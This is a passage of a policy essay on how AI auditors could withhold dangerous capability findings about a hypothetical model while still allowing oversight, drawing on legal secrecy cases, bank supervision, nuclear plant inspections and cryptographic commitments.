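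The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, distinguishes more sharply between disclosure to the public and disclosure to the regulator. Developers sign the code voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those with the most capable models agree to give the AI Office, part of the European Commission, a detailed report on each model's risks by the time they release it. They may not redact this report unless national-security law requires them to, so a signatory cannot normally hide a dangerous capability finding from the AI Office.

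The public is entitled to less, because signatories have to publish a summary only if, and as far as, this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. They can remove material that would weaken their safeguards or expose commercial secrets, and unlike California's law, the code doesn't require them to describe and justify each redaction. A developer could argue that publishing a finding about Tern would increase the risk, and so say nothing in public. But any summary it publishes has to include a high-level description of the results, and leaving out a serious finding would be hard to reconcile with the code.

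These rules mainly bind developers, and none of them requires an outside auditor to publish its findings. Under the European code, developers should pass auditors' reports to the AI Office as far as confidentiality agreements allow, but auditors keep control over publishing their own findings. An auditor could therefore probably refuse to confirm or deny a finding about Tern, if its contract allowed it.

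The auditor would find it harder to hide that it had examined Tern at all, because California's SB 53 requires large developers to state how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model. Keeping the client list secret was the easiest way for an auditor to protect its findings, but the law has made that much harder for the largest developers' released models.

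## What the public loses when a hazard is hidden

People may know that an audit took place without knowing whether the auditor found a hazard. A hidden hazard affects the people who live near it, those who pay for the response, and the legislators who are supposed to oversee it, as well as the adversaries and defenders who might act on it.

### Deep and shallow secrets

Pozen (2010), in *Deep Secrecy*, imagines an employee whose boss held a closed-door meeting about her performance. If she knows about the meeting but not what people said there, the discussion is a shallow secret. If she does not know the meeting happened, it is a deep secret. The sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele introduced these terms in 1988, mainly for disputes between private parties, and Pozen, a legal scholar, adapted them to governments.

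Pozen calls a government secret deep if a small group of similar officials hides its existence from the public and from other officials, so that outsiders cannot learn about it, check it or influence what the group does with it. A secret is shallow if ordinary citizens understand that officials are withholding something relevant and can roughly estimate what it is. Most secrets fall between these extremes, and Pozen places them by asking how many people know that there is a secret, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how soon they know it. A plot to kill a foreign leader is a deeper secret if only a few CIA officers know about it than if some Justice Department lawyers also know, because the lawyers might object that it is illegal.

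A neither-confirm-nor-deny response creates a secret between deep and shallow. When an auditor gives one about Tern, everyone can see that the auditor is withholding an answer, so the answer is a shallow secret. But outsiders cannot tell whether the auditor has found anything, so any finding is hidden almost as well as a deep secret. Pozen notes that a secret's depth can depend on how broadly one describes it. During the Second World War, Americans knew that their government was developing weapons, but hardly anyone could have guessed that one was an atomic bomb.

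How deep a secret is also depends on whether anyone asks about it. A reporter who is refused an answer can complain or take the question to a legislator. If nobody thinks to ask about Tern, there is no refusal to complain about, and the finding stays an entirely deep secret. Pozen sees the same weakness in FOIA, because requesters have to describe the records they want and cannot do so if they don't know the records exist. An auditor could make its secrets somewhat shallower by publishing a list of the subjects on which it never confirms or denies anything.

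Pozen accepts that deep secrecy is sometimes useful. He imagines that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, has detected a new virus but does not yet know how severe it is. Saying nothing for a while may prevent a panic over something harmless, but it also stops people from taking precautions. The agency is expert in the medical side of that choice, but has no special skill in weighing it against everything else that people value. Similarly, an AI auditor may know better than anyone what Tern can do, but this does not qualify it to decide how much risk other people should run without knowing it.

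### Public rules for keeping secrets

In *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996), the political scientists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson argued that a policy of secrecy should be open to public debate and justification. Officials cannot ask the public to approve a particular secret without revealing it, but they can ask it to approve the rules for keeping secrets of that kind. Thompson later called this "second-order publicity". For instance, the executive order that governs classification in the United States is public, so Americans can argue about whether it is too broad.

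An auditor that always refuses to confirm or deny biological findings could meet this condition by publishing its reasons along with the policy, which it has to announce anyway. The policy would also pass a strict test from the philosopher Immanuel Kant, who held that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its guiding principle could not survive being made public. Pozen observes that many deep secrets fail this test because officials keep them deep so that nobody can object.

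A public rule about secrecy doesn't justify everything officials do under it. Gutmann and Thompson count the US government's wartime radiation experiments on people as a deep secret, although everyone knew that the military was keeping secrets. Pozen suggests that the experiments were so unexpected that the public had no real notice of them. Similarly, an auditor gives fair notice if it announces that it never discusses findings about biological weapons, but not if it announces only that it withholds "sensitive results", which could include almost anything.

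### Nuclear weapons at West Loch

In the 1970s the US Navy decided to move ammunition and weapons stored around Oahu, Hawaii, to a site called West Loch. A 1969 environmental law requires federal agencies to write a detailed impact statement for any major action that would significantly affect the environment, and to publish it unless FOIA allows them to withhold it. The Navy made a shorter assessment, found no significant effect, and so did not write a full statement. It built 48 earth-covered storehouses at the site. It acknowledged that they could hold nuclear weapons but would neither confirm nor deny that they did.

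In March 1978, a group of people who lived near the site or used the area for recreation sued, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Catholic Action of Hawaii Peace Education Project v. Brown* (1979). They complained mainly that the Navy had ignored the risk of a nuclear accident so close to three air facilities. The trial judge sided with the Navy. The appeals court reversed that decision in 1980 and ordered the Navy to publish a "hypothetical" statement assessing the dangers of storing nuclear weapons at West Loch, without conceding that any were stored there.

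The U.S. Supreme Court overturned this order in *Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii* on 1 December 1981, when the storehouses were already in use. Justice William Rehnquist wrote that, under the rules Congress set, FOIA governed what agencies must publish, and it protected classified information. Judges could not invent a new kind of document to avoid this limit. If the Navy did plan to store nuclear weapons at West Loch, it had to write a statement for internal use. But the site's ability to hold them did not by itself require a statement, and whether the Navy had obeyed the law was "beyond judicial scrutiny".

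This left the neighbours unable to tell three situations apart. There might be no nuclear weapons at West Loch, in which case the Navy owed nobody a statement. The Navy might be storing them there after studying the dangers in private, as the law required. Or it might be storing them without having studied the dangers, which would be illegal. The Navy would refuse to answer in all three cases, and the neighbours could not get a court to find out which was true.

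Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by Justice William Brennan, agreed with the result but thought the Court had understated the Navy's duties. He stressed that secrecy does not excuse an agency from writing the statement, and that the agency must release any separable unclassified parts. This would probably have been little help for West Loch. Only a plan to store nuclear weapons there would require a statement, so publishing even a harmless page would suggest that such a plan existed. Blackmun himself accepted that an agency could hide the existence of a statement.

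Under the appeals court's idea, the Navy could have avoided this problem by writing a hypothetical statement for every site that could hold nuclear weapons, because the statements would have revealed nothing about where the weapons were. Rehnquist rejected the idea because Congress had not provided for such a document, and he did not argue that it would reveal the secret.

### A court order that hid itself

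In February 2022 someone at Britain's Ministry of Defence emailed a spreadsheet outside the government. UK Defence Journal's *Afghan allies failed by years of delay and secrecy say MPs* reports that it appeared to cover about 150 people, but it contained the details of thousands of Afghans who had applied to move to Britain, many of them in danger from the Taliban because they had worked with British forces. Counts range from about 18,500 applications to more than 33,000 records.

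The ministry found out in August 2023, when part of the list appeared on Facebook. It asked the High Court to forbid anyone from revealing the breach. On 1 September Mr Justice Robin Knowles went further than the ministry had asked and granted a "super-injunction", which also kept the order itself secret. The public could not learn of the breach or that a court was stopping journalists from reporting it. This hid much more than a Glomar response would have, because the public saw no refusal that anyone could challenge.

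Mr Justice Chamberlain, who took over the case, recognised that the order had shut down the ordinary ways of holding a government to account, and called the result a "scrutiny vacuum". The High Court's *Ministry of Defence -v- Global Media and Entertainment Ltd and others* (2025) gives his reasons for still keeping the order in November 2023. The ministry believed there was a real risk that the Taliban, who might not know about the list, would obtain it if they heard of the breach and could then kill or injure many thousands of people whom Britain had no realistic way to protect. This is close to the argument for hiding an AI finding, which is that adversaries would start searching once they knew there was something to find.

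By the spring of 2024 the government was planning to relocate about 20,000 people, at a cost of "several billion pounds". At a two-day private hearing, lawyers for several news organisations questioned a ministry witness. Special advocates, who can see secret evidence but cannot discuss it freely with the side they represent, asked further questions in a closed session. Chamberlain then decided to end the order. He thought a programme this large could not stay secret, and that keeping it from the public was wrong in principle. The Court of Appeal disagreed and restored the order in July 2024.

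The order ended because the government reviewed its own policy. Paul Rimmer, a retired civil servant who had taken no part in the earlier decisions, supervised the review, and Chamberlain received the report on 25 June 2025. Rimmer concluded that the Taliban getting the list was "unlikely to substantially change an individual's existing exposure", because so much other data was already available to them. He also thought they were unlikely to target someone merely for being on it. Within two weeks the ministry had asked the court to lift the order, which ended at noon on 15 July 2025.

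Rimmer's review described the danger in 2025, so it does not prove that the ministry was wrong in 2023. But it undermined the evidence both courts had relied on. Chamberlain said that others should consider whether judges are right to give so much weight to official assessments of this kind. Judges in the United States also defer to such assessments.

The court has since returned to hiding only the content, so newspapers can now discuss the breach. Under the High Court's *Ministry of Defence -v- Global Media and Entertainment Limited and others* (2026), an order dated 23 July, nobody may publish personal data from the list without permission from the ministry or the person concerned.

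While in force, the order also kept the breach out of the media, although journalists at several organisations knew about it. Kaminsky's secret lasted less than two weeks after he announced that there was something to find. The Afghan secret was safer partly because the public had no reason to look for it, and partly because anyone who broke the order risked prison. An AI auditor can ask people to sign a contract to keep quiet, but it has no court order to bind people who haven't signed.

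### The warnings to Silicon Valley Bank

Bank supervision is closer to the consistent refusal that an AI auditor might adopt. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, examines many banks, rates them and sends them written warnings about problems they must fix. Its rules forbid banks to disclose their ratings, good or bad, or any warnings. People know about the examinations and the rule, but they can't tell from silence about a particular bank what the examiners found. The main exception is a formal enforcement order, which regulators usually publish.

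Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups in California, roughly tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. It put much of its new deposits into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. About 94% of its deposits had no federal insurance, so its customers had good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble. But they did not know that in late 2021 examiners had found serious weaknesses in the bank's plans for coping with a rush of withdrawals, or that in August 2022 the examiners had rated its governance and controls as deficient.

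On 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had lost about $1.8 billion by selling bonds and wanted to raise new capital. Customers withdrew about $42 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on 10 March. On 28 April the Federal Reserve published a review led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision, along with many of its confidential findings about the bank. When the bank failed it had 31 unresolved warnings, about three times as many as similar banks had. Barr blamed its managers, but also wrote that supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was and had not made it fix known problems quickly enough.

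Anyone who read the bank's accounts could see its main weakness. At the end of 2022, some of its bonds were worth about $15 billion less than their stated value, which was nearly as much as the bank's entire capital. Most depositors missed this or did not act on it. Because of the secrecy, they had no way to learn that the examiners also had doubts about the managers who would have to deal with the problem.

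The strongest argument for keeping such warnings secret is that publishing them can start a run, even on a bank that could have recovered. The events of 9 March support this, since customers fled within a day of hearing bad news. But the bank would have been better able to repay customers who left in late 2021, when interest rates had not yet risen much and the bonds had lost relatively little. Secrecy gave the bank more than a year to fix its problems, and the bank did not use that time well.

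### Who loses, and what defenders of secrecy reply

People cannot protect themselves from a danger they do not know about. The Afghans on the list learned of the breach on the day the order ended, according to AfghanEvac, a group that campaigns for Afghans who worked with Western forces. Part of the list had appeared on Facebook nearly two years earlier. In May 2024 Chamberlain concluded that secrecy was probably protecting the people Britain had offered to move, though there was a significant chance that it was endangering some of them. He thought secrecy was probably harmful overall for the larger group without an offer. These people could not expect a flight out, and because they did not know about the breach, they had no particular reason to move house or change their phone numbers.

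The ministry answered that it could not warn thousands of people without alerting the Taliban. That is a good reason for silence only if someone is protecting every person who isn't warned. The same applies to AI. Heron's developer is acting on everyone's behalf while it repairs the safeguards. But if Tern's weights are open and its developer cannot repair the copies, people outside the confidential briefings have to rely on whatever precautions others happen to take.

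The US military normally refuses to confirm or deny that there are nuclear weapons at any particular place. But after an accident, Defense Department guidance allows officials to confirm their presence when public safety requires it, for instance so that people nearby will evacuate or take shelter. Officials can also confirm or deny their presence to calm widespread alarm. Because the exception applies only after an accident, using it at one base reveals nothing about the others.

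The need for such an exception was clear in September 1980, when a Titan II missile exploded in its silo near Damascus, Arkansas. The blast threw the missile's nuclear warhead out of the silo, but the Air Force would not publicly confirm that there had been a warhead. An exception for accidents can help people escape, but it comes too late for neighbours like those at West Loch, who wanted to challenge the choice of site before anything went wrong. An auditor could make a similar exception and confirm a finding about Tern once there were signs that someone was using the model to prepare an attack. The auditor would have to decide in advance which signs would count.

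Secrecy also prevents legislators from overseeing the response. After the Afghan order ended, the chair of Parliament's Defence Committee complained that its members had been "kept in the dark". While the order was in force, the government created a secret relocation route and committed large sums to it without the usual debate. According to EIN, a British immigration-law news service, the Public Accounts Committee found in November 2025 that the ministry had no clear method for identifying the route's costs. The ministry estimated them at about £850 million, excluding legal expenses. Public Law for Everyone's *The Afghan super-injunction case* (2025) highlights Chamberlain's view that decisions open to scrutiny are more legitimate and likely to be better.

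Officials may reply that they can brief a few legislators in confidence. US law lets the president limit notice of some covert actions to eight congressional leaders, and Pozen thinks that even a small group sharing a secret is less troubling if its members have different loyalties. But legislators who are briefed may be unable to use what they learn. John Healey told Parliament in 2025 that in December 2023, when he was the opposition's defence spokesman, a minister had briefed him on the Afghan breach and served him with the order at the same meeting. He could not tell his colleagues or raise the subject in public. A confidential briefing is more useful if the legislators who receive it can withhold money, demand changes or force a vote.

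People are also unlikely to lose their jobs over a failure that nobody knows about. Silicon Valley Bank's managers could leave warnings unresolved without customers or most investors asking why, and the examiners could do the same without Congress asking. Defenders of confidentiality can point out that accountability came later. The Federal Reserve published a critical review of its own work within two months of the bank's collapse, and in January 2025 the federal deposit insurer sued 17 of the bank's former executives and directors. In Britain, the Defence Committee published *Shifting heaven and earth?* (2026) on 30 July 2026. According to *MoD Afghan data breach was a 'foreseeable systemic failure', MPs find* (Markson, 2026), the committee described a wider failure of governance and blamed "prolonged secrecy, weak accountability, fragmented delivery and inadequate challenge".

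But these inquiries were possible only because the secrets came out, one when a bank failed and the other when a court order ended. The West Loch secret did not come out in court, so the judges never learned whether the Navy had done its duty. Similarly, if Tern's developer ignored a dangerous finding and no attack followed, outsiders might never discover its carelessness, and the next developer would have less reason to be careful.

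Organisations with nothing to hide also lose, because they cannot prove it. Banks cannot publish their supervisory ratings, and a policy of consistently refusing to say whether a hazard was found would restrict developers of clean models in the same way. In March 2023, when customers were also withdrawing money from other regional banks, a bank with excellent ratings could not publish them to reassure people. Other banks then paid much of the cost of rescuing depositors through a special charge. Similarly, if the Navy had no nuclear weapons at West Loch, it could not say so to calm its neighbours.

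Bank regulators have a strong argument for keeping ratings secret. If sound banks could publish theirs, people would infer that the other banks had poor ratings, and some of those banks might fail because of the suspicion alone. Secrecy also benefits sound banks, because examiners can speak frankly and a rumour about one bank is less likely to spread to the rest. Sound banks can still publish audited accounts and show that they hold plenty of capital. An AI developer has fewer ways to reassure customers, who have nothing as standard as a balance sheet for judging a model's biological risk. Secrecy would therefore harm developers with no hazard to hide more than it harms sound banks.

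Officials can also use a secret to protect themselves. MPs concluded that the Ministry of Defence had used secrecy as a "shield" against accountability, according to Vibe 107.6's *MoD breach was a foreseeable failure that left Afghans in danger say MPs*. The Independent quotes the caseworker who first alerted the government to the breach as saying that the ministry had continued to prioritise limiting its own accountability. Knowing that a secret exists does not fully protect the public against this. The law professor Jenny-Brooke Condon has written about shallow secrets that conceal illegal or potentially illegal government conduct, and a Glomar response could also conceal such conduct. Outsiders cannot tell how many of the more than 5,000 Glomar responses given in five years spared someone embarrassment.

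Some evidence favours the ministry. It had not originally asked for the order to be secret, an independent judge made it secret, and the ministry applied to end it within days of Rimmer's report. But officials would have told the court that lives were at risk whether their reasons for secrecy were honest or not. Chamberlain could test that claim because he could see the secret evidence and call witnesses. Someone who receives a refusal from a private AI auditor has no judge to test the auditor's reasons, and would have to trust that it was protecting the public rather than its client or its own reputation.

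## Ways to check a refusal without publishing the secret

A private auditor could arrange for other people to check its refusals. Courts, regulators and cryptographers have developed several ways to test a secret without publishing it, but each detects only some abuses.

### A trusted reader

An auditor can show its full report to one independent person or body. Judge Carney read the FBI's hidden pages in this role, and METR does the same with passages that a developer has cut. The public learns only that someone independent has looked. That reader can catch an auditor that claims to be protecting the public but is protecting its client, or a developer that is using the secrecy to delay a repair.

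The reader of an AI audit could be a regulator, such as the EU's AI Office, or a second auditor. California's SB 53 requires developers to keep their unredacted text for five years, so even a reader appointed later could see it.

A reader sees only what other people provide, and the government at first misled Carney about what it had provided. A reader of AI audits should therefore be able to question the testers directly and compare the report with a list of every test they ran.

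A reader may also hear only one side. In American FOIA cases, the agency's public affidavit at least gives the requester something to respond to. Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance, goes further and appoints a lawyer to argue for complainants excluded from its hearings. An auditor's reader could ask a health official, sworn to secrecy, to make the best case for publishing.

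If the auditor sends the reader a report only when it has found something dangerous, anyone who learns that the reader has Tern's report knows the result. The auditor therefore has to send the reader every report, including those on models where it found nothing dangerous.

### Assumed facts and Apple's encryption order

Under Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the Home Secretary can give a company a technical capability notice, a secret order that can make the company change its service so the authorities can get data from it. In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that Apple had received one, requiring it to keep a way into its users' encrypted data. Apple took the case to the tribunal, and the Home Office would neither confirm nor deny that there was a notice.

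According to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal's *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2025), the government first wanted to hide the case itself and asked the judges not to list the hearing publicly. The judges replied that an entirely secret hearing would be "a truly extraordinary step". They published the date, the case number and their own names, but not the names of the parties.

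The BBC, nine other media organisations and several campaign groups then sent written arguments for openness, and two of the groups asked to attend. The judges could not let them in, because that would have revealed who the parties were before the government had argued for keeping them secret. Instead, the tribunal's own counsel presented their arguments at the private hearing on 14 March. On 7 April the judges ruled that the "bare details" could be public: Apple was suing the Home Secretary over her power to issue these notices. They did not say whether she had issued one.

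In July 2025 the tribunal told the government and Apple to agree on a set of assumed facts. Judges using this method decide what the law would be if the facts were true, without saying whether they are. They might assume that a minister has ordered a company to keep access to the data of users worldwide, then decide whether the Act allows such an order. The public learns the limits of the power but not whether anyone has used it. Computer Weekly's *WhatsApp is refused right to intervene in Apple legal action* (2025) reports that the Home Office could meanwhile keep refusing to confirm or deny the notice.

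This method can expose a government that is using secrecy to shelter a power it does not have, but not an abuse that depends on what really happened, such as a minister's failure to consider a less intrusive order. The assumed facts are also hard to write. If they match the real notice closely, they may reveal it, and if they don't, the ruling may not apply to it. *Our case against UK Government's secret surveillance orders*, by Privacy International, which had its own claim, complained that everyone had to "sustain the fiction that the order does not exist", which might hinder the legal argument.

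Nobody found out how well the method would have worked. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that Britain had withdrawn the notice and issued another aimed at British users, according to Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge*. The tribunal soon dismissed Apple's claim because of a "change in circumstances". Apple brought a new claim in July 2026, and the government again refused to say whether a notice existed.

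It lost that argument on 19 November 2026. Mr Justice Chamberlain, who had handled the Afghan case, was one of the three judges. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2026) describes a hearing in three parts: one in public, one without the campaign groups, and one without the campaign groups or Apple. The tribunal's counsel argued on behalf of the excluded parties.

The government's witness said that ministers and officials had "consistently neither confirmed nor denied" any notice to Apple. But The Times and the Financial Times had both cited government sources. The Home Office said it had investigated and found no source, but gave no details. The judges concluded that ministers, senior officials or special advisers had authorised the press briefings (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*). The government had also let Apple brief the US vice president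 and attorney general. The judges held that the Home Secretary had failed to show that confirming the notice would damage national security (Crane, 2026, *Julian Milford KC, Christopher Knight KC and Raphael Hogarth in Apple case*).

In 2025 the tribunal said it must accept the Home Secretary's view of such damage unless that view was irrational or legally flawed. It has now ruled against her twice, so a reader who must defer heavily to the secret-keeper can still be a real check. Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026) credits the judges with testing her claims against the evidence, and notes that the government produced no assessment showing that the April 2025 disclosures had done any harm. An auditor's reader could use the same test by asking, after each release, whether the harm the auditor predicted had followed.

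An American court might well have upheld the refusal, because unnamed sources in a newspaper do not count as official acknowledgment. The British judges instead considered whether the government had kept to its own policy. Similarly, an auditor is no longer refusing consistently if its staff hint at results to reporters.

The content of the notice is still secret, and the tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful. The tribunal expects a full hearing in the first half of 2027. Stanciuc reports that the judges can decide two of Apple's five arguments entirely in public. One is about whether the power covers interception outside Britain, and the other is whether the government can use it to regulate the security a company offers its customers.

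An outside panel could also question an AI developer on assumed facts. It might ask what the developer would do, and how quickly, if one of its public models gave a novice material help with a biological weapon. The panel could criticise the answer in public without knowing anything about Tern. This would expose a developer with no plan, but not one that ignores its plan.

### Reporting only that a result crossed a threshold

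The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspects security at nuclear power plants, partly by staging mock attacks on them. Its inspectors grade each weakness by colour. The NRC tells the public that a plant has a finding above the lowest grade, but does not officially disclose the grade or what was wrong.

The NRC used to publish more of its security results. Its staff concluded both before and after the attacks of September 2001 that the published results gave attackers no undue help, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2008), an advocacy group. In 2004 the commissioners nevertheless told staff to "make no information publicly available" about plants' security performance, and the group complained that they never publicly explained why. The NRC's *Basis Document for Security Cornerstone of the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) recounts that the commissioners later relented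 in part and let the public know that an inspection had taken place and had produced findings.

The current rule is in an inspection manual chapter dated 14 May 2026 (NRC, 2026). In a public letter about a plant, staff may write that "one or more greater-than-Green security inputs" exist, but must not give their number, their colour or any other detail. The operator gets the details in a separate letter. If security problems push a plant into a worse category, the NRC also notifies the state's governor, and in more serious cases the Department of Homeland Security and Congress.

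Those categories can undo the concealment. The NRC places every plant in a numbered column according to its worst results and publishes the column. Suppose a plant's only result above Green is one security finding:

| Hidden grade | Security significance | Public column |
|---|---|---|
| White | Low to moderate | 2 |
| Yellow | Substantial | 3 |
| Red | High | 4 |

Anyone who can see that the plant's other results are Green can normally use its column to work out the grade that the letter leaves out. However, a White weakness that the operator found itself leaves the plant in column 1, and several Yellow findings also put it in column 4. A serious safety problem at the same plant would also make the grade harder to infer. The signature is another clue, because a division director signs for column 2 and a regional administrator for columns 3 and 4.

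This kind of report lets neighbours see that a plant had a problem worth extra inspections, without telling an attacker where the weakness is. It also exposes an operator that would otherwise claim perfect security. Its value depends on the quality of the inspections, though, and those are changing. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that after 2028 NRC staff will observe a mock attack that the plant's own operator runs. A plant could then stay Green because the test had become easier.

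An AI auditor could admit that there is a finding, rather than neither confirm nor deny it, by reporting that a threshold has been crossed. It could still hide the area by announcing that Tern had crossed the threshold in at least one of five areas. An attacker would then have five areas to try. But if the auditor also published a risk category for Tern that depended on the area, it would repeat the NRC's mistake.

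### Pooled and delayed counts

An auditor can also publish totals that name nobody. The NRC does this every year in a report to Congress, and keeps the details of each finding in a separate enclosure that the public cannot see. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* gives these figures for 2025:

| What the NRC counted | Total |
|---|---|
| Security inspections | 162 |
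| Findings of all kinds | 64 |
| Findings above Green | 0 |
| Mock attacks staged | 33, in 18 inspections |
| Mock attacks that exposed an ineffective defence | 2 |

The public can use such totals to catch an inspector that never finds anything or a regulator that lets an industry get steadily worse, but not to catch neglect at one plant. The totals are also hard to interpret. Findings fell by 48% from 2024, while inspections fell by only 10%. The NRC attributes the drop to fewer problems in areas such as cybersecurity, but also to a change in how it inspects, so a reader can't tell how much safer the plants became.

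Pooling hides an individual only if the pool is large and the total is neither zero nor the whole pool. A total of zero clears every plant. It is harder to tell where the two ineffective defences were. If they were at different sites, each of the 18 inspected sites has an 11.1% chance of having had one.

AI has far fewer leading developers than that. Suppose an auditor tests one model from each of five developers and announces that one model had a dangerous capability. An outsider would put the chance for each developer at 20%. Each of the four clean developers can rule itself out, so it would put the chance for each of the others at 25%. If three of them announce their clean results, only two developers remain and the chance for each is 50%. When the fourth does the same, outsiders know that the dangerous model came from Tern's developer. This could become a problem for the anonymised incident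 totals that California will publish, since so few companies have to report.

Frequent updates are also dangerous. Suppose the auditor reports 3 findings in 20 audits at the end of March, and 4 in 21 at the end of April. Anyone who knows that Tern was the only model audited in April can subtract one total from the other and learn that the new finding was about Tern.

The auditor could wait until the pool is larger, or publish a range such as "fewer than five". Waiting also gives developers time to make repairs, so a correct guess does less harm. But with only a few developers, the pool might take years to fill, and defenders would get the warning long after they needed it.

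### Sealing an answer in advance

Readers of a total also have to trust whoever did the counting. A commitment lets an auditor fix its answer today, keep it hidden, and prove later that the answer has not changed. Commitments often use a hash function, a public procedure that turns any text into a short code. The same text always gives the same code, and changing one letter gives a completely different code. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from its code or to find two texts that share a code.

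To seal its answer about Tern, the auditor would take these steps:

1. It writes the statement m, which says "finding" or "no finding", and pads it with blanks to a fixed length.
2. It draws a new random number r, 256 binary digits long.
3. It calculates the code H(r, m), where H is the hash function, and publishes the code somewhere that it cannot alter later, such as a newspaper.
4. On the opening date it publishes r and m. Anyone can calculate H(r, m) again and check that the code matches.

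The random number matters because there are only two possible statements. If the auditor published H(m) alone, a reporter could calculate the codes for "finding" and "no finding" and see which one matched. A random number of four decimal digits would hardly help, because it has only 10,000 possible values and a laptop could try all 20,000 combinations of number and statement in well under a second. A random number of 256 binary digits has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, too many for any computer to try.

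The auditor also needs a new r for each model. If it reused an r, two clean models would have identical codes, and opening one entry would let anyone test the other.

The code is always the same size, but without fixed lengths the file that the auditor stores or sends to a reader could vary in size, and a longer file might suggest that there was more to report. Fixed lengths also set the boundary between r and m. If r could contain letters and be of any length, a string ending in "no finding" could later be passed off as an r ending in "no", followed by the statement "finding".

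An auditor should seal exactly one entry for every model it audits, whatever the result. If it sealed an entry only when it found something, it would reveal the number of its findings, and probably the date of each. Sealing exactly one entry per model also stops the auditor from cheating by sealing one for each possible answer and later opening whichever suits it.

A commitment prevents an auditor from pretending, after an attack, that it had warned the developer or found nothing. If the Navy had sealed a dated answer at the time, the neighbours at West Loch might have learned years later whether it had studied the dangers. But the code proves only what the auditor wrote, which may be false. The auditor can also refuse to open the entry or claim to have lost r, so somebody else should keep a copy.

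American judges approve many surveillance orders under seal so that suspects don't find out, which makes it hard for the public to check how judges and police use them. In *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (2018), Jonathan Frankle and colleagues proposed that judges, law-enforcement agencies and technology companies all publish commitments to what they had done. The colleagues included Shafi Goldwasser, the cryptographer whom Anthropic and OpenAI cited in December 2026.

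The paper adds two tools that an AI auditor could borrow. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a hidden statement meets a rule without revealing the statement. For example, a company could prove that its actions were consistent with the judge's order. Multi-party computation lets several people calculate a total without showing one another their own figures. Rival auditors could use it to count their findings jointly, although a total of one among five developers would be just as revealing as before.

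Anthropic used hashes in a simpler way when it announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. It published hashes of the details of many unfixed software flaws the model had found, and promised to reveal the details after the flaws were fixed. This let Anthropic show later that it had known about the flaws in April. It openly said that the flaws existed and hid only their details. A detailed technical report is also much harder to guess than a choice between "finding" and "no finding", so the random number matters less there than it would for Tern.

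### A worked procedure

An auditor could combine these methods. In this invented example, the auditor tests whether eight models, including Tern, would help with biological weapons in early 2027. It has already published its rules, which apply only to biological results, and it reports everything else openly.

The tester publishes the same sentence about each model, changing only the name and the entry number: "We tested Tern for help with biological weapons; we neither confirm nor deny any finding, and entry 14 opens on 30 September." With each sentence it publishes a sealed entry, a fixed-length form that states the result, its severity and the reason for secrecy. The methods go in a separate file, which the auditor does not have to open on the same date.

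The auditor names its reader publicly so that people know where to complain. The reader might be a retired judge with a scientific adviser. Someone other than the developers should choose and pay them. The reader gets the full report on all eight models and each r, so they can open an entry if the auditor won't.

| Date in 2027 | If Tern has a finding | If Tern is clean | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
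| 31 March | The auditor seals the finding and tells the developer | The auditor seals the clean result and tells the developer | Eight matching sentences and eight codes |
| 30 April | The reader tests the reason for secrecy and the repair plan | The reader checks that the tests were thorough | A notice that the reader has read all eight reports |
| 30 June | The reader checks that the new safeguards work | The reader does nothing | Nothing new |
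| 30 September | The auditor opens the entry | The auditor opens the entry | All eight results, without dangerous methods |

The last column is the same in both cases until September, apart from side signals such as new safeguards on Tern. Until then, contracts must bar developers of clean models from announcing their results.

The expiry date is the hardest part to keep consistent. If the auditor could postpone the opening for Tern alone, the postponement would reveal the finding. The auditor could instead allow the reader to postpone all eight entries together, once, for three months, but even this reveals something. Suppose each model has a 10% chance of a finding, independently of the others, and the reader postpones whenever there is at least one. The chance of at least one finding among eight models is 57%, so a postponement raises the chance for each model from 10% to 17.6%. With fewer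 models, it would rise further. An auditor that tested only Tern could not postpone at all without revealing the finding.

The safety override lets either the auditor or the reader break the secrecy early without the other's consent. They might use it if someone appears to be preparing an attack with Tern's help, if thieves copy its weights, or if the developer misses the June deadline for safeguards. They would first publish what defenders need to act, and name Tern if people have to stop using it.

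The developer should start reducing the danger immediately rather than wait until June. When NRC inspectors find a security weakness, they make sure the plant adds protection, such as extra armed guards, until it has corrected the problem. Tern's developer could similarly block a broad range of biology questions from the day the auditor reports the finding. The auditor's rules should put this protection ahead of keeping the secret.
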